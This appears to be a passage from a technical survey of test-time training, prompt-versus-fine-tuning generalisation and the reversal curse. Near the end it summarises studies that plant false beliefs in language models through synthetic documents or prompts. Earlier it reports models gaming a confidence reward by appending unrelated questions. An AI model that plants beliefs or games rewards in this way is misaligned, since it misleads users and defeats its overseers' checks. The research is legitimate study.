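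BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 language and reasoning tasks, gives a cleaner comparison because the model had no preparatory fine-tuning, the transformations used on the grids were unavailable, and there was no voting. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters received ten examples of each task, and the table gives averages over five random selections of those examples.

| What the model did with the ten examples | Accuracy |
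|---|---|
| Nothing (no examples) | 40.9% |
| Read them in the prompt | 50.5% |
| Trained on each pair separately | 51.5% |
| Practised with hidden answers, one fixed prompt | 55.7% |
| Practised with hidden answers, 40 shuffled orders | 57.8% |

Twelve tasks improved by at least two points, with the four largest gains including matching parentheses and ordering adjectives. The score for evaluating Boolean expressions, however, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that training helps most with structured patterns that pretraining covered badly and least with step-by-step calculation, but they leave the question open.

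A single LoRA shared by all 27 tasks did better than a separate one for each task, whereas on ARC separate LoRAs did better. For example, training on logic puzzles with five objects also helped on puzzles with three. The ARC puzzles look alike but follow unrelated rules, so what the model learned from one probably interfered with what it learned from another. What a model learns in these training steps can therefore carry over to other tasks if the tasks are related and the model can tell them apart.

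### Learning a text while reading it

Most long documents contain no worked examples, but every next token in them can serve as a label without annotation. Tandon and colleagues start with a toy model that has no attention, so its predictions depend only on the current token. When it reads "Zorvan Pelt", it predicts what follows "Zorvan", gets it wrong and takes a gradient step. The next time "Zorvan" appears, the model gives "Pelt" a higher probability, and it can have stored this information only in its weights.

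Their full method, TTT-E2E, keeps attention over the latest 8,000 tokens and takes a step after every 1,000:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average of ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁) over the 1,000 tokens)

Here ℓₜ is the loss on token t, the same next-token loss as in pretraining. The steps change only the small ordinary networks in the last quarter of the layers. Each of these is paired with a frozen network that preserves what the model learned before release.

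Ordinary pretraining prepares a model poorly for test-time training because it optimises the starting weights W₀ to predict well without further updates, whereas at test time the model processes most tokens with weights that have already changed. TTT-E2E therefore pretrains W₀ to minimise the loss after the updates, which requires computing gradients through the gradient steps themselves. In the toy model, taking steps from ordinary starting weights barely helped, while taking them from weights pretrained for these updates gave predictions almost as good as those of full attention.

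In tests on books, models with 3 billion parameters and the 8,000-token window alone fell further behind full attention as the context grew. With the training steps, they slightly outperformed full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens and processed the longest contexts 2.7 times faster. Some of that lead appears within the first 1,000 tokens, before the first training step, so it can't come from learning from the book. Most of the lead comes from the early part of the text. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights can specialise in predicting the text just ahead because later steps will provide the weights for later text.

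Training steps at test time do not preserve details. In a test of finding a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, full attention scored 0.99, TTT-E2E 0.06 and the plain window 0.07. A model of this kind might learn from a long ledger that dates are day-first but be unable to return an invoice number from the opening pages.

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, add such updates to existing models and leave attention alone. Each layer's small network ends with a weight matrix W, and for each block of text the method changes it by

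W ← W + η Σₜ vₜzₜᵀ

where zₜ is the activation that W receives at token t, and vₜ is a target built from the tokens that come next. With single numbers, let "Zorvan" produce an activation of 2, let "Pelt" correspond to a target of 3, and let η be 0.1. W then grows by 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.6. When "Zorvan" returns with the activation 2, the output moves by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the direction of "Pelt". Earlier methods of this type used the current token as the target, and Feng and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this would leave the probability of "Pelt" almost unchanged.

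Two copies of Qwen3-4B received the same further training on about 35 billion tokens, one with the updates and one without. On RULER, a benchmark for long contexts, the copy with updates averaged 96.1 against 96.6 for the other at 4,000 tokens, 78.7 against 74.3 at 64,000, and 77.0 against 74.8 at 128,000. The paper describes the advantage as widening with length, but it peaks at 64,000. The effect was larger in 4-billion-parameter models pretrained from scratch with window attention, where the updates raised the score at 8,000 tokens from 9.9 to 26.8. Full attention without updates scored 38.1.

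### Training or memory?

Since the 1980s, researchers have used the name "fast weights" for weights that change with the current data, alongside slow weights that rarely change. In-Place TTT resets its fast weights at the end of each document. The process can reasonably be called training, since it consists of gradient steps on a loss. TTT-E2E even uses the same loss as pretraining and the standard training software.

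Calling it memory is just as reasonable. In the rule above, the size of each update does not depend on the current value of W, so the final matrix is the starting matrix plus a running sum over the text. When an activation recurs, this sum returns the stored targets, weighted by how well each old activation matches the new one. A linear attention head does the same with its keys and values, as in the regression example. Tandon and colleagues note that an earlier fast-weight method becomes linear attention if every gradient is taken at the starting weights. They also describe the updated weights as long-term memory and the attention window as short-term memory.

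Defining learning as a change in the weights is awkward here, because the same calculation would count as learning if a programmer stored its result in a matrix, but not if the programmer stored the keys and values separately. Either way, a reset leaves nothing stored for the next document, but resetting is optional. Tandon and colleagues cite a robot controller that trained on its own video stream and improved much more without resets.

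### Lowering surprise on unlabelled questions

Hu and colleagues train on the questions that people ask, without any answers. The signal is perplexity, which measures how surprising the model finds a text:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | earlier tokens))

for a text of T tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. The method updates a LoRA, Δθ, by gradient steps that lower the perplexity of each question:

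Δθ ← Δθ − η S(x) ∇perplexity(x)

The factor S(x) gives more weight to surprising questions. It is zero for questions with a perplexity of about 20 or less, because the model has little to learn from them.

It is not obvious why getting used to questions should improve the answers. Hu and colleagues' argument concerns the direction of the step. Write g_x for the gradient of the log-probability of the question, and g_y for that of the correct answer given the question. After a small step on the question alone,

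log P(y | x) rises by about η (g_x · g_y)

so the step helps if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Hu and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1 8B on 400 batches of 50 questions and answers each, and the product was at least zero in 98.75% of them. A batch average can hide individual questions on which the step does harm.

The table gives Llama 3 8B's scores for answers on geography, agriculture, medicine and finance. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. In the offline version, the model adapted to the test questions before it was scored on them. In the online version, it answered questions as they came and updated after every 100, which is closer to real use.

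| Field | No training | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 0.245 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| Agriculture | 0.083 | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Medicine | 0.127 | 0.237 | 0.134 |
| Finance | 0.233 | 0.324 | 0.246 |

The gains in medicine and finance nearly disappear in the online setting. A model can also raise its word-overlap score by picking up the style of a field, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean it gets more facts right. On school word problems, which have a definite right answer, the offline method helped some models much more than others. Llama 3.2 3B improved from 77.6% to 91.0%, and Qwen2.5 7B from 83.8% to 84.2%.

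Several older methods from image recognition train a model to be more confident in its own outputs. One of them, Tent, cut Llama 3 8B's geography score from 0.245 to 0.078.

### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (2025), by Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, uses majority voting as a source of training labels. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning. For each unlabelled question the model draws N answers, and the most common one, y*, serves as if it were correct. *TTVS* (2026), a later variant, writes the reward for answer i as

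rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = y*, and 0 otherwise

The weights then move uphill on the expected reward:

θ ← θ + η ∇ E[r(y, y*)]

In practice, such a step makes the rewarded answers more probable and the others less so.

Zuo and colleagues report that test-time training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the AIME 2024 competition from 16.7% to 43.3%, equivalent to 13 of 30 questions instead of 5. Its score rose from 38.6% to 67.5% on AMC, an easier competition, and from 50.6% to 84.2% on the MATH-500 benchmark. These figures come from the team's presentation slides, and the published abstract gives a larger relative gain on AIME, about 211%. The trained model also beat the majority vote of the original model and came close to a model trained on the same questions with the true answers.

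The most interesting of these results is that the trained model beat the vote. The vote supplied the labels, so if the model had learned about each question separately, training could have done little more than bring a single answer up to the vote's level. The model probably did better because lessons from questions with a correct majority carried over to questions with a wrong one, which cannot happen with independent sampling. Still, these scores are for the questions the model trained on, so they measure how well it adapted to that test set, not how well it would answer new questions.

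The method works only if the most common answer is right often enough. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of the most common answer. If the right answer starts at 40% and the rest are split among many wrong ones, it rises to 57%, 73% and 84% over three rounds. On the invoice, the wrong reading, 4 March, starts at 80%, so the correct one, 3 April, falls from 20% to 11%, 6% and 3%. After a few more rounds the model would hardly ever produce 3 April, so drawing more answers would no longer reveal the mistake.

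Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, call this confirmation bias. Proposed fixes change either the label or how it is used. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise relies on marking some answers as wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards all the information in minority answers, including correct ones. Neither fix would obviously help with the invoice, where 80% agree on the error. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool before they count, which could help if, for instance, the accounts software rejects a date that falls before the order.

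A weak reward signal does more harm the longer the model trains on it. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B for 300 steps on mathematics problems, using rewards based on the model's own confidence, a method related to majority voting. Accuracy rose steeply in the first pass over the data and later collapsed. One version of the model had learned to add unrelated questions to its answers because it was confident about those, and others repeated themselves without solving the problem. The reward had almost no correlation with accuracy during training, so without labels, nobody running such a system could tell when to stop. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites both gains under spurious rewards and cases of collapse, and says the field lacks a formal account of when the model's own labels are reliable.

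### How this differs from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning prepares a model for inputs it will receive later, whereas test-time training adapts it to the current inputs. The other differences between them mostly follow from this.

| Method | Training data | Correct answers | End of the change | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with hidden answers | A few examples from one prompt, and copies of them | Only for the examples | After the task | That task |
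| TTT-E2E, In-Place TTT | The document, in blocks of about 1,000 tokens | None | End of the document | The rest of that document |
| Hu and colleagues' method | Thousands of unlabelled questions from one field | None | When someone removes the LoRA | Questions from that field |
| TTRL | A set of unlabelled questions and the model's own answers | None | When someone discards the trained copy | That set, and perhaps similar questions |
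| Fine-tuning | A dataset that the developer chooses, often thousands of examples or more | Usually | When a new version replaces it | Every user of that version |

Hu and colleagues use labels to set fine-tuning apart, describing it as training on labelled data. This distinction fits their own method, but practice with hidden answers also uses labels, and developers can fine-tune on raw text. The methods in the lower rows of the table are similar to each other. For example, if a developer kept the weights after a TTRL run and released them to everyone, the result would be a model fine-tuned on labels that came from votes.

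### When a training step does harm

Fine-tuning averages its gradients over many examples, so the oddities of any one of them matter little. A step on a single prompt has no such protection. Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, show why lowering the loss on a prompt can make the answer worse. The probability of an answer y given a prompt x is

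P(y | x) = P(x, y) / P(x)

and training on the prompt raises P(x) by design. The answer becomes more likely only if P(x, y), the probability of prompt and answer together, rises by a larger factor. A model that lowers its loss on an invoice by memorising the supplier's address raises P(x) and learns nothing about the date.

Step size matters just as much. Xu, Chen and Yin took up to five steps on each prompt with one fixed step size, measured the model's loss on the correct answer, and then reset the model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the loss per answer token was 2.21 with no steps, 2.19 after one, 5.85 after two and 11.50 after five. The probability it gave the correct tokens fell from about 11% on average to about one in 100,000. The same procedure barely affected Qwen3-32B, whose loss went from 2.18 to 2.17 after five steps.

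Xu, Chen and Yin's remedy is a small network that reads the prompt and sets a separate step size for each layer at each training step. With it, Llama's loss fell to 1.66 after one step and was still near 1.70 after five. The best step sizes differed by orders of magnitude between neighbouring layers, and most of the benefit came from the first step. But the method still needs labels before test time, because the small network learned from about 30,000 examples with correct answers for each combination of dataset and model. The researchers acknowledge that the network may transfer poorly to very different tasks.

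Training steps at test time helped most when the prompt contained the answer. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, Llama 3.2 3B's word-overlap score rose from 0.708 to 0.735 after five steps. On NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without a passage, the score fell from 0.277 to 0.251. A gradient step can draw the model's attention to what a prompt contains, but it cannot supply a fact missing from both the prompt and the weights.

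Resetting the weights after every prompt limits the damage from a bad update to one answer, but it also discards anything useful the model learned. Keeping the changes lets both lessons and errors build up, and the model may drift away from its original abilities. Hu and colleagues found that after training on questions from other fields, a model kept more of its skill at school mathematics when only a LoRA was updated than when all the weights were. Updating only a LoRA slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

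### What a proof says about beating in-context learning

Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners*, analyse the simplest case, a single linear attention layer that takes one gradient step. In the two-point regression example, the layer multiplied its sum of products, 10, by a frozen factor of 0.2 and found the correct slope of 2. A layer with a badly matched factor of 0.5 estimates a slope of 5 and predicts 15 at x = 3, where the right answer is 6. Given one more labelled point, (4, 8), it predicts 20. One step on the squared error changes the factor to

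0.5 + 2η × 4 × (8 − 20) × 10 = 0.5 − 960η

which is 0.2 when η is 1/3,200. The prediction at x = 3 is then 6. Extra rounds of reasoning would have left the factor at 0.5.

The general result is for inputs with d numbers each, n examples in the context and k more for training. It measures the error relative to a model that always answers zero. If pretraining covered all directions equally and the labels contain no noise, the frozen layer's error is about d/(n + d), and one step from the pretrained weights, of the best possible size, lowers it by about

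k/(k + d) × (d/(n + d))³

With k = d, the error falls from 0.91 to 0.53 when n = d/10, but only from 0.50 to 0.44 when n = d, so the training step helps more when the context is short.

However, the training examples have labels too. If a frozen layer pretrained for longer contexts could read all n + k examples, the same formula would put its error at d/(n + k + d), or 0.48 and 0.33 in the two cases. In this setting, reading all the examples is never worse than taking the step, so the theorem shows that training can substitute for a long context. Gozeten and colleagues' test on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, is consistent with this. After training steps, the model did almost as well with 200 rows in its context as it had with 1,000, but the steps used 1,000 labelled rows. The method reduced the computation needed for prediction, but not the number of labels.

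A training step at test time can beat in-context learning when the new task lies outside what pretraining covered. In the extreme case, the frozen weights leave out the direction the task depends on, and no number of examples in the context can make up for it. A gradient step can add that direction to the weights, and it works even better starting from zero than from the pretrained weights. Starting from zero also works better on tasks that pretraining did cover, once there are enough training examples (k above 4d/3 when n = d), because a single step adds only a rank-1 matrix, which cannot cancel the rest of what pretraining put in the weights. Small models with the GPT-2 architecture showed the same crossover on regression tasks that differed from their training.

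The proof covers a one-layer model without softmax, with random inputs, linear rules and a single training step. It also uses a fixed split between context and practice examples instead of hiding each one in turn. The BIG-Bench Hard results are more direct evidence that training on examples can work better than only reading them, because the model had the same ten labelled examples either way and gained 7.3 points from practising on them. The results across tasks are also consistent with the theory. Training hurt accuracy most on Boolean expressions, a task that Akyürek and colleagues think the model had probably met in pretraining.

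## Does a model generalise better from text in its prompt or from fine-tuning?

On BIG-Bench Hard, a model did better after training on ten examples than after only reading them in its prompt. With facts, the prompt usually works better. A model can often draw conclusions from a sentence in its prompt that it cannot draw after fine-tuning on the same sentence. The best-known example is inferring "B is A" from "A is B".

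### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, with the name and description always in the same order. They then asked the model about the facts in both directions. The table gives results for the largest model (175 billion parameters).

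| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

On reversed questions, the fine-tuned model gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the dataset. Using larger models, more data or extra facts stated in both orders did not help. When the prompt contained the fact instead, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed it 97% to 100% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours the prompt, because the prompt held only the relevant fact and three solved examples, while the fine-tuned model had to find the fact among many.

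Models also seem to recall real facts better in one direction than the other. GPT-4 could name a parent for 79% of the celebrities in the study, but when given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4's training data is not public.

Next-word training explains much of the failure. The loss on each token depends only on the tokens before it, so the sentence about Daphne Barrington trains

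P(director of "A Journey Through Time" | Daphne Barrington)

and not the probability of the name given the film. The name is also a training target, but it comes first, so the model only learns to produce it more often in general. Imagine a tiny model that stores one score for every pair of input and output. A gradient step on this sentence changes the scores in the row for "Daphne Barrington" and leaves the row for the film alone. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a similar result for a simplified transformer. After training in one direction, the right answer to the reverse question beats each wrong one by a margin of exactly zero.

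The same training objective rewards a model for reversing facts within a single text. Documents often state a fact in one order and use it in the other a few lines later, so a model that can reverse what it has just read predicts them better. When the sentence is in its context, the model can use attention to get from the film to the name.

The objective can't be the whole explanation, though. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained ordinary transformers on artificial facts in which each person and relation had its own vector instead of a name made of tokens. The models saw some facts in both directions and others in only one, and they learned to supply the missing direction. Their mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranking, was between 0.81 and 0.98. A score of 1 would mean the right answer always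 came first. Wang and Sun conjecture that language models fail because they represent a name differently when reading it and when predicting it, and so never connect the two.

### The same data in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. They invented most of the words in the material so that the model could not answer from what it learned in pretraining.

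| Material | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities from Berglund and colleagues | 3,600 sentences | Pick the name that fits a description |
| Comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | 100 comparisons, each in 10 sentences | Are glon more or less dangerous than femp? |
| Syllogisms, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | 69 examples | How are troff and yomp related? |
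| A hierarchy of 110 categories with properties, modelled on real animals and objects | 2,200 short articles | Reversals, two-step deductions, and properties of categories for which the articles give only the parent category |

On the celebrity questions, the model was nearly perfect with the whole dataset in its prompt but scored close to zero after fine-tuning. That was worse than the original model, which scored near chance (25% with four names to choose from). The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had appeared as answers in training, whatever the description.

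The advantage of the prompt was smaller on the nonsense comparisons. On syllogisms, fine-tuning scored above chance, but the prompt scored much higher. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can get some syllogisms right by association, since a model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without using logic. This shortcut fails when "all" becomes "some".

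On the hierarchy, the model generalised moderately better overall from the prompt than from fine-tuning. This was true even though the prompt held only a random eighth of the articles, a limit set because longer prompts confused the model. But the prompt helped very little with categories for which the articles gave only the parent category.

Fine-tuning sometimes did as well as prompting, or better. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B answered some questions, including syllogisms, better after fine-tuning than from its prompt. Fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals on the hierarchy, where other facts supported the same conclusion. For example, if the articles say that eagles have wings, a model can associate eagles with birds without reversing "birds include eagles".

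Another exception concerns procedures. Lampinen and colleagues invented a variant of calculus in which the rule for a product is

u × v → v × u + u′ × v′

where u′ and v′ are the transformed versions of u and v. Since 35ˣ becomes x³⁵ and sin becomes "meep", 35ˣ × sin(x) turns into sin(x) × 35ˣ + x³⁵ × meep(x). The test used combinations of functions that the examples had left out. The prompt was better when there were few examples, but adding more made little difference to it, while fine-tuning kept improving.

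The study covers one model family from 2024, and its invented words may have distorted the comparison. When the team replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the model did much worse at learning from its prompt. However, *New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) independently supports the same conclusion, using 75 plausible news items and 375 questions about their consequences. One item defines the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters did well with a news item in the prompt and poorly after fine-tuning on it. The two smaller models struggled even with the item in the prompt.

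### Using the prompt to improve the training data

A model that can draw the right inferences from its prompt can also write them down as training data. Lampinen and colleagues prompted a model to rephrase and reverse single sentences, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also yielded "zax are shorter than trillips". They also put the whole dataset in the prompt and asked the model for everything that followed from one document when combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset scored close to the near-perfect result from putting the data in the prompt on the celebrities, and often scored higher on the hierarchy. Park and colleagues had models write questions and answers about each news item. For the larger models, fine-tuning on these nearly matched putting the news in the prompt on mathematics and coding.

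How much a model learns from fine-tuning depends heavily on the layout of the new data. When Park and colleagues placed the news item before the questions and answers in each training example, the model learned almost nothing, because the item made the answers easy to predict and so the gradient was small. For an answer with probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the answer's score has size 1 − p. If the news item in the context makes the answer 95% likely, the gradient is 0.05. If the model has to answer from its weights and gives the right answer a 5% chance, the gradient is 0.95, nineteen times as large.

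Augmenting the training data improves generalisation only for the facts that are augmented. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two invented hierarchies and added inferences for only one of them. On the other hierarchy, the model did no better than one fine-tuned without any added inferences.

They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to recall relevant facts in a chain of reasoning before answering. This moves knowledge from the weights into the context, where the model can combine it more easily. On two-step deductions, the method worked about as well as putting the whole dataset in the prompt, and the improvement carried over to the second hierarchy.

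Questions that simply reversed a learned fact remained hard. When asked which free-diver swam with the Kraken, the model listed fictional celebrities and recalled what each was known for, because it had learned the facts in that direction, from name to description. This works only if the model comes up with the right name and recognises it as the answer, and accuracy stayed well below what the model reached with the facts in its prompt. Without reasoning, even 16 attempts per question did not help.

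Putting the original text back into the context avoids having to guess in advance which inferences people will need. In *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), small transformers trained from scratch on artificial relations scored near zero on 200 reversals left out of the training data, but answered most of them correctly when the matching forward fact was in their context. The experiment always retrieved the right fact, which real systems can't count on. The models also had to learn how to use retrieved text. Without training examples that showed a relation and its reverse together, they answered only about 12% correctly.

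### One fact or two entries?

Other repairs change the training objective. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two. The first trains a model to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. The second gives an ordinary next-word model a copy of the sentence with gaps, followed by the full sentence, and trains it to predict the full sentence. Many facts appeared in both directions during training, and the models were tested on the reverse of facts that had appeared in only one.

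| Facts | Filling in blanks | Next-word training with a gapped copy | Either method, never filling in the first item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

Ordinary next-word training scored near zero. The last column shows that the repairs work only if the model practises producing the answer to the reverse question. For the celebrity facts, this means filling in the name from the description.

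Coda-Forno and colleagues then tested whether the model stored both directions as one fact. They found that the internal activations behind a fact were far from those behind its reverse. They also trained a simple classifier to recognise the step from a fact to its reverse. When the model had been trained on next-word prediction, the classifier could not distinguish this step from the step to an unrelated fact. When the model had been trained on blank-filling, the classifier confused it with the step to another fact about the same item. Both results suggest that the model stored the two directions separately. However, the distances are averages over only 20 facts, and the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complicated link is still possible.

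*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that a diffusion language model, which also uses context on both sides, avoided the reversal curse at every data size tested. This may likewise be because the model learned an entry for each direction. If so, a better score on reversals is little evidence that a model can draw other conclusions it never practised in training.

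### The wording of the question

A model may fail to retrieve a fact, even in the trained direction, because the question has a different form from the training text. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-410M, on sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y", with invented countries. The model completed these sentences correctly 99.5% of the time. When the request was a list item, "- Capital of X:", it got none right, and training four times as long did not help.

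Another copy of the model first practised on different countries, with each capital given in five forms, including questions and short dialogues. It then had the same training on the new capitals as the first model and answered the list item correctly 97.7% of the time, although neither stage had used that form. Practice with currencies instead of capitals worked nearly as well, and even practice with wrong capitals helped a good deal. The first model had therefore learned the facts but not how to recall them from that request. The benefit of practice did not extend fully to every form, since accuracy on "X's capital is" was only 16.5%.

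*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which fine-tuning on some subjects taught a model a way of accessing knowledge that also worked for other subjects. Fine-tuning can thus teach a general skill even when the model generalises little from the individual facts it learns.

### Rules and nearest examples

Suppose the accounts office has three kinds of invoice and receives a fourth.

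| Supplier's country | Invoice | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | PDF | Day first |
| Germany | Paper | Day first |
| United States | Paper | Month first |
| United States | PDF | ? |

A learner that looks for the simplest rule would infer that the country determines the date format and read the new date month-first. A learner that compares whole examples would be undecided, because the new invoice is as similar to the German PDF as to the American paper invoice. Psychologists call the first kind of generalisation rule-based and the second exemplar-based.

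In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave this test to small transformers, using vectors with two features instead of invoices. The models always followed the rule when the three known cases were in the training data, but split evenly between the two answers when the cases were in the context.

The contrast was weaker in models trained on ordinary language. In a test with invented labels for coloured shapes, a model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule from its context, one with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion generalised almost purely by similarity. Small transformers also learned to follow rules from context if their training had required it. So the tendency depends on training and model size as well as on whether the information is in the context or the weights. Chan and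 colleagues did not test how the large models generalise from their weights, because that would have required retraining them.

Results from later tests on larger models are mixed. *MIRAGE* (2024) found that when GPT-4o and other models worked out a pattern from examples, they relied on examples close to the case in question, and the influence of examples faded with distance. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) flipped the labels on film reviews and other texts. On one dataset, small models kept to the usual meaning of the words, while large ones often followed the prompt. Many models switched back and forth between the two behaviours. GPT-5's success with altered arithmetic shows that a strong model can infer a rule from its prompt, at least when the rule is simple.

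Fine-tuning does not always lead a model to learn rules either. In another *MatheMagic* experiment, fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on eight altered versions of arithmetic did not teach it to work out a ninth from examples, unless the ninth was extremely simple.

These results are consistent with the reversal curse if we distinguish general rules from single facts. Training on many cases that share a rule can teach the model that rule, because it helps predict all of them. Training on a sentence about one person only pushes the model to store what it needs to predict that sentence.

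### The case for weights

One argument for fine-tuning is capacity. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give it a formal version by counting how many bits of uncertainty about a question a model saves by using some data. For both context and weights, on average,

gain = bits stored about the question + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is the benefit of learning what answers generally look like, which even an uninformative example can provide. Decoding loss is stored information that the model fails to use. Ignoring prior repair, suppose the office's records contain 5 bits about a question. If all the records fit in the context and the model uses 3 bits, the decoding loss is 2 bits, so a fine-tuned version can do at most 2 bits better. But if the context window holds only a fifth of the records, and so perhaps 1 bit, a fine-tuned model that uses 3 bits will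 do much better.

Chlon and Huang's experiments on predicting air pressure around wings broadly agree with this. A model trained on 128 wing designs beat one that read them as context in every run, but with 32 designs the in-context model did better in two runs out of three. These were not language models, however, and the formula cannot be used to predict how large the decoding loss will be.

The second argument is that a fine-tuned model uses what it learned without a reminder and holds on to it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, either with the most convincing of 20 prompts or by LoRA fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One false fact was that cakes usually bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. With both methods, the model applied the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code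 for a smart oven. But when another model argued against the fact over four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the fine-tuned one usually kept it. Blatant falsehoods, such as a new law of gravity, were fragile even after fine-tuning.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger tried to make a model believe false facts placed in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, and then put new facts in the tag. The share of answers in which the model used the new fact as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt, rose from 9% before fine-tuning to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000. Under repeated challenge, however, it still abandoned the new facts more often than models fine-tuned on a single fact. Those single-fact models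 became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

Persistence is an advantage only if the fact is true. A model is right to drop the false 450 °F claim when someone challenges it. Fine-tuning is better for an office that wants its own date convention to survive a confused user, as long as the convention is right. The 40,000 documents count against fine-tuning as well as for it, since a short prompt conveyed the same fact well enough for the model to use it.

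The third argument is that some skills are hard to put into words. An experienced bookkeeper may recognise a suspicious invoice without being able to list the signs, and a model could learn from thousands of labelled invoices what no written note would capture. This is plausible and consistent with the invented calculus and BIG-Bench Hard results. But neither result tests it directly, and the calculus had rules that someone could write on a page. There is much stronger controlled evidence for a narrower point, that models fine-tuned on plain statements of new facts often fail to draw conclusions that a capable model can draw from the same statements in its prompt.

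### What to expect of each

Suppose the office learns that Meyer GmbH writes dates day-first. With that sentence in the prompt, a capable model can read Meyer's dates, answer "Which supplier writes dates day-first?" and combine the fact with Meyer's payment terms to work out when a bill is due. It can do none of this if the software doesn't retrieve the sentence, and a small model may fail even with the sentence in its prompt.

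After fine-tuning on the sentence alone, the model could probably complete "Meyer GmbH writes dates…" but might not name Meyer when asked which supplier writes dates that way, or read 03/04 correctly on an actual invoice. Adding the reversed sentence and some worked invoices to the training data would probably fix both problems, but someone would have to anticipate those uses first.

A model fine-tuned on thousands of invoices from hundreds of suppliers could learn to infer the date convention from the supplier's address and the other dates on the page, even for suppliers it has never seen and without retrieving a note. It would be less reliable on an invoice unlike any in the training data, such as one from a German firm that uses the American convention, but a single line in the prompt stating the convention could correct this.

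## How can one tell whether a system improved through experience?

Suppose the accounts office gives its model a file of notes, and over a month the share of invoices it reads correctly rises from 60% to 80%. The notes may have caused this, but the later invoices may also have been easier, or the provider may have switched to a better model. A steady 80% would be even weaker evidence that the notes helped. The office needs to know how the same model would have done on the same invoices without the notes. Snorkel AI (2026), a company whose researchers helped build Continual Learning Bench, asks whether the first nine problems in a series have helped a model by the time it reaches the tenth.

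### Gain

The gain that Asawa and colleagues measure makes this comparison between a run with the history and a run without it. On problem t it is

gₜ = rₜ (stateful) − rₜ (stateless)

where r is the reward, meaning the score on that problem. Whatever makes a problem easy or hard affects both runs and drops out of the difference. The table shows two invented systems that each read four invoices.

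| Invoice | System A with history | System A without | System B with history | System B without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

System B learned from experience and System A did not, although only System A's scores rise. System A's scores rise only because its invoices get easier, and its gain from experience is zero. System B's history raises its score by 0.15 per invoice, but its scores stay flat because its invoices get harder.

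Raw gains are hard to compare between systems, because one that already scores 0.90 can gain at most 0.10. The normalised gain therefore divides by the room for improvement:

ĝ = (average stateful − average stateless) / (maximum − average stateless)

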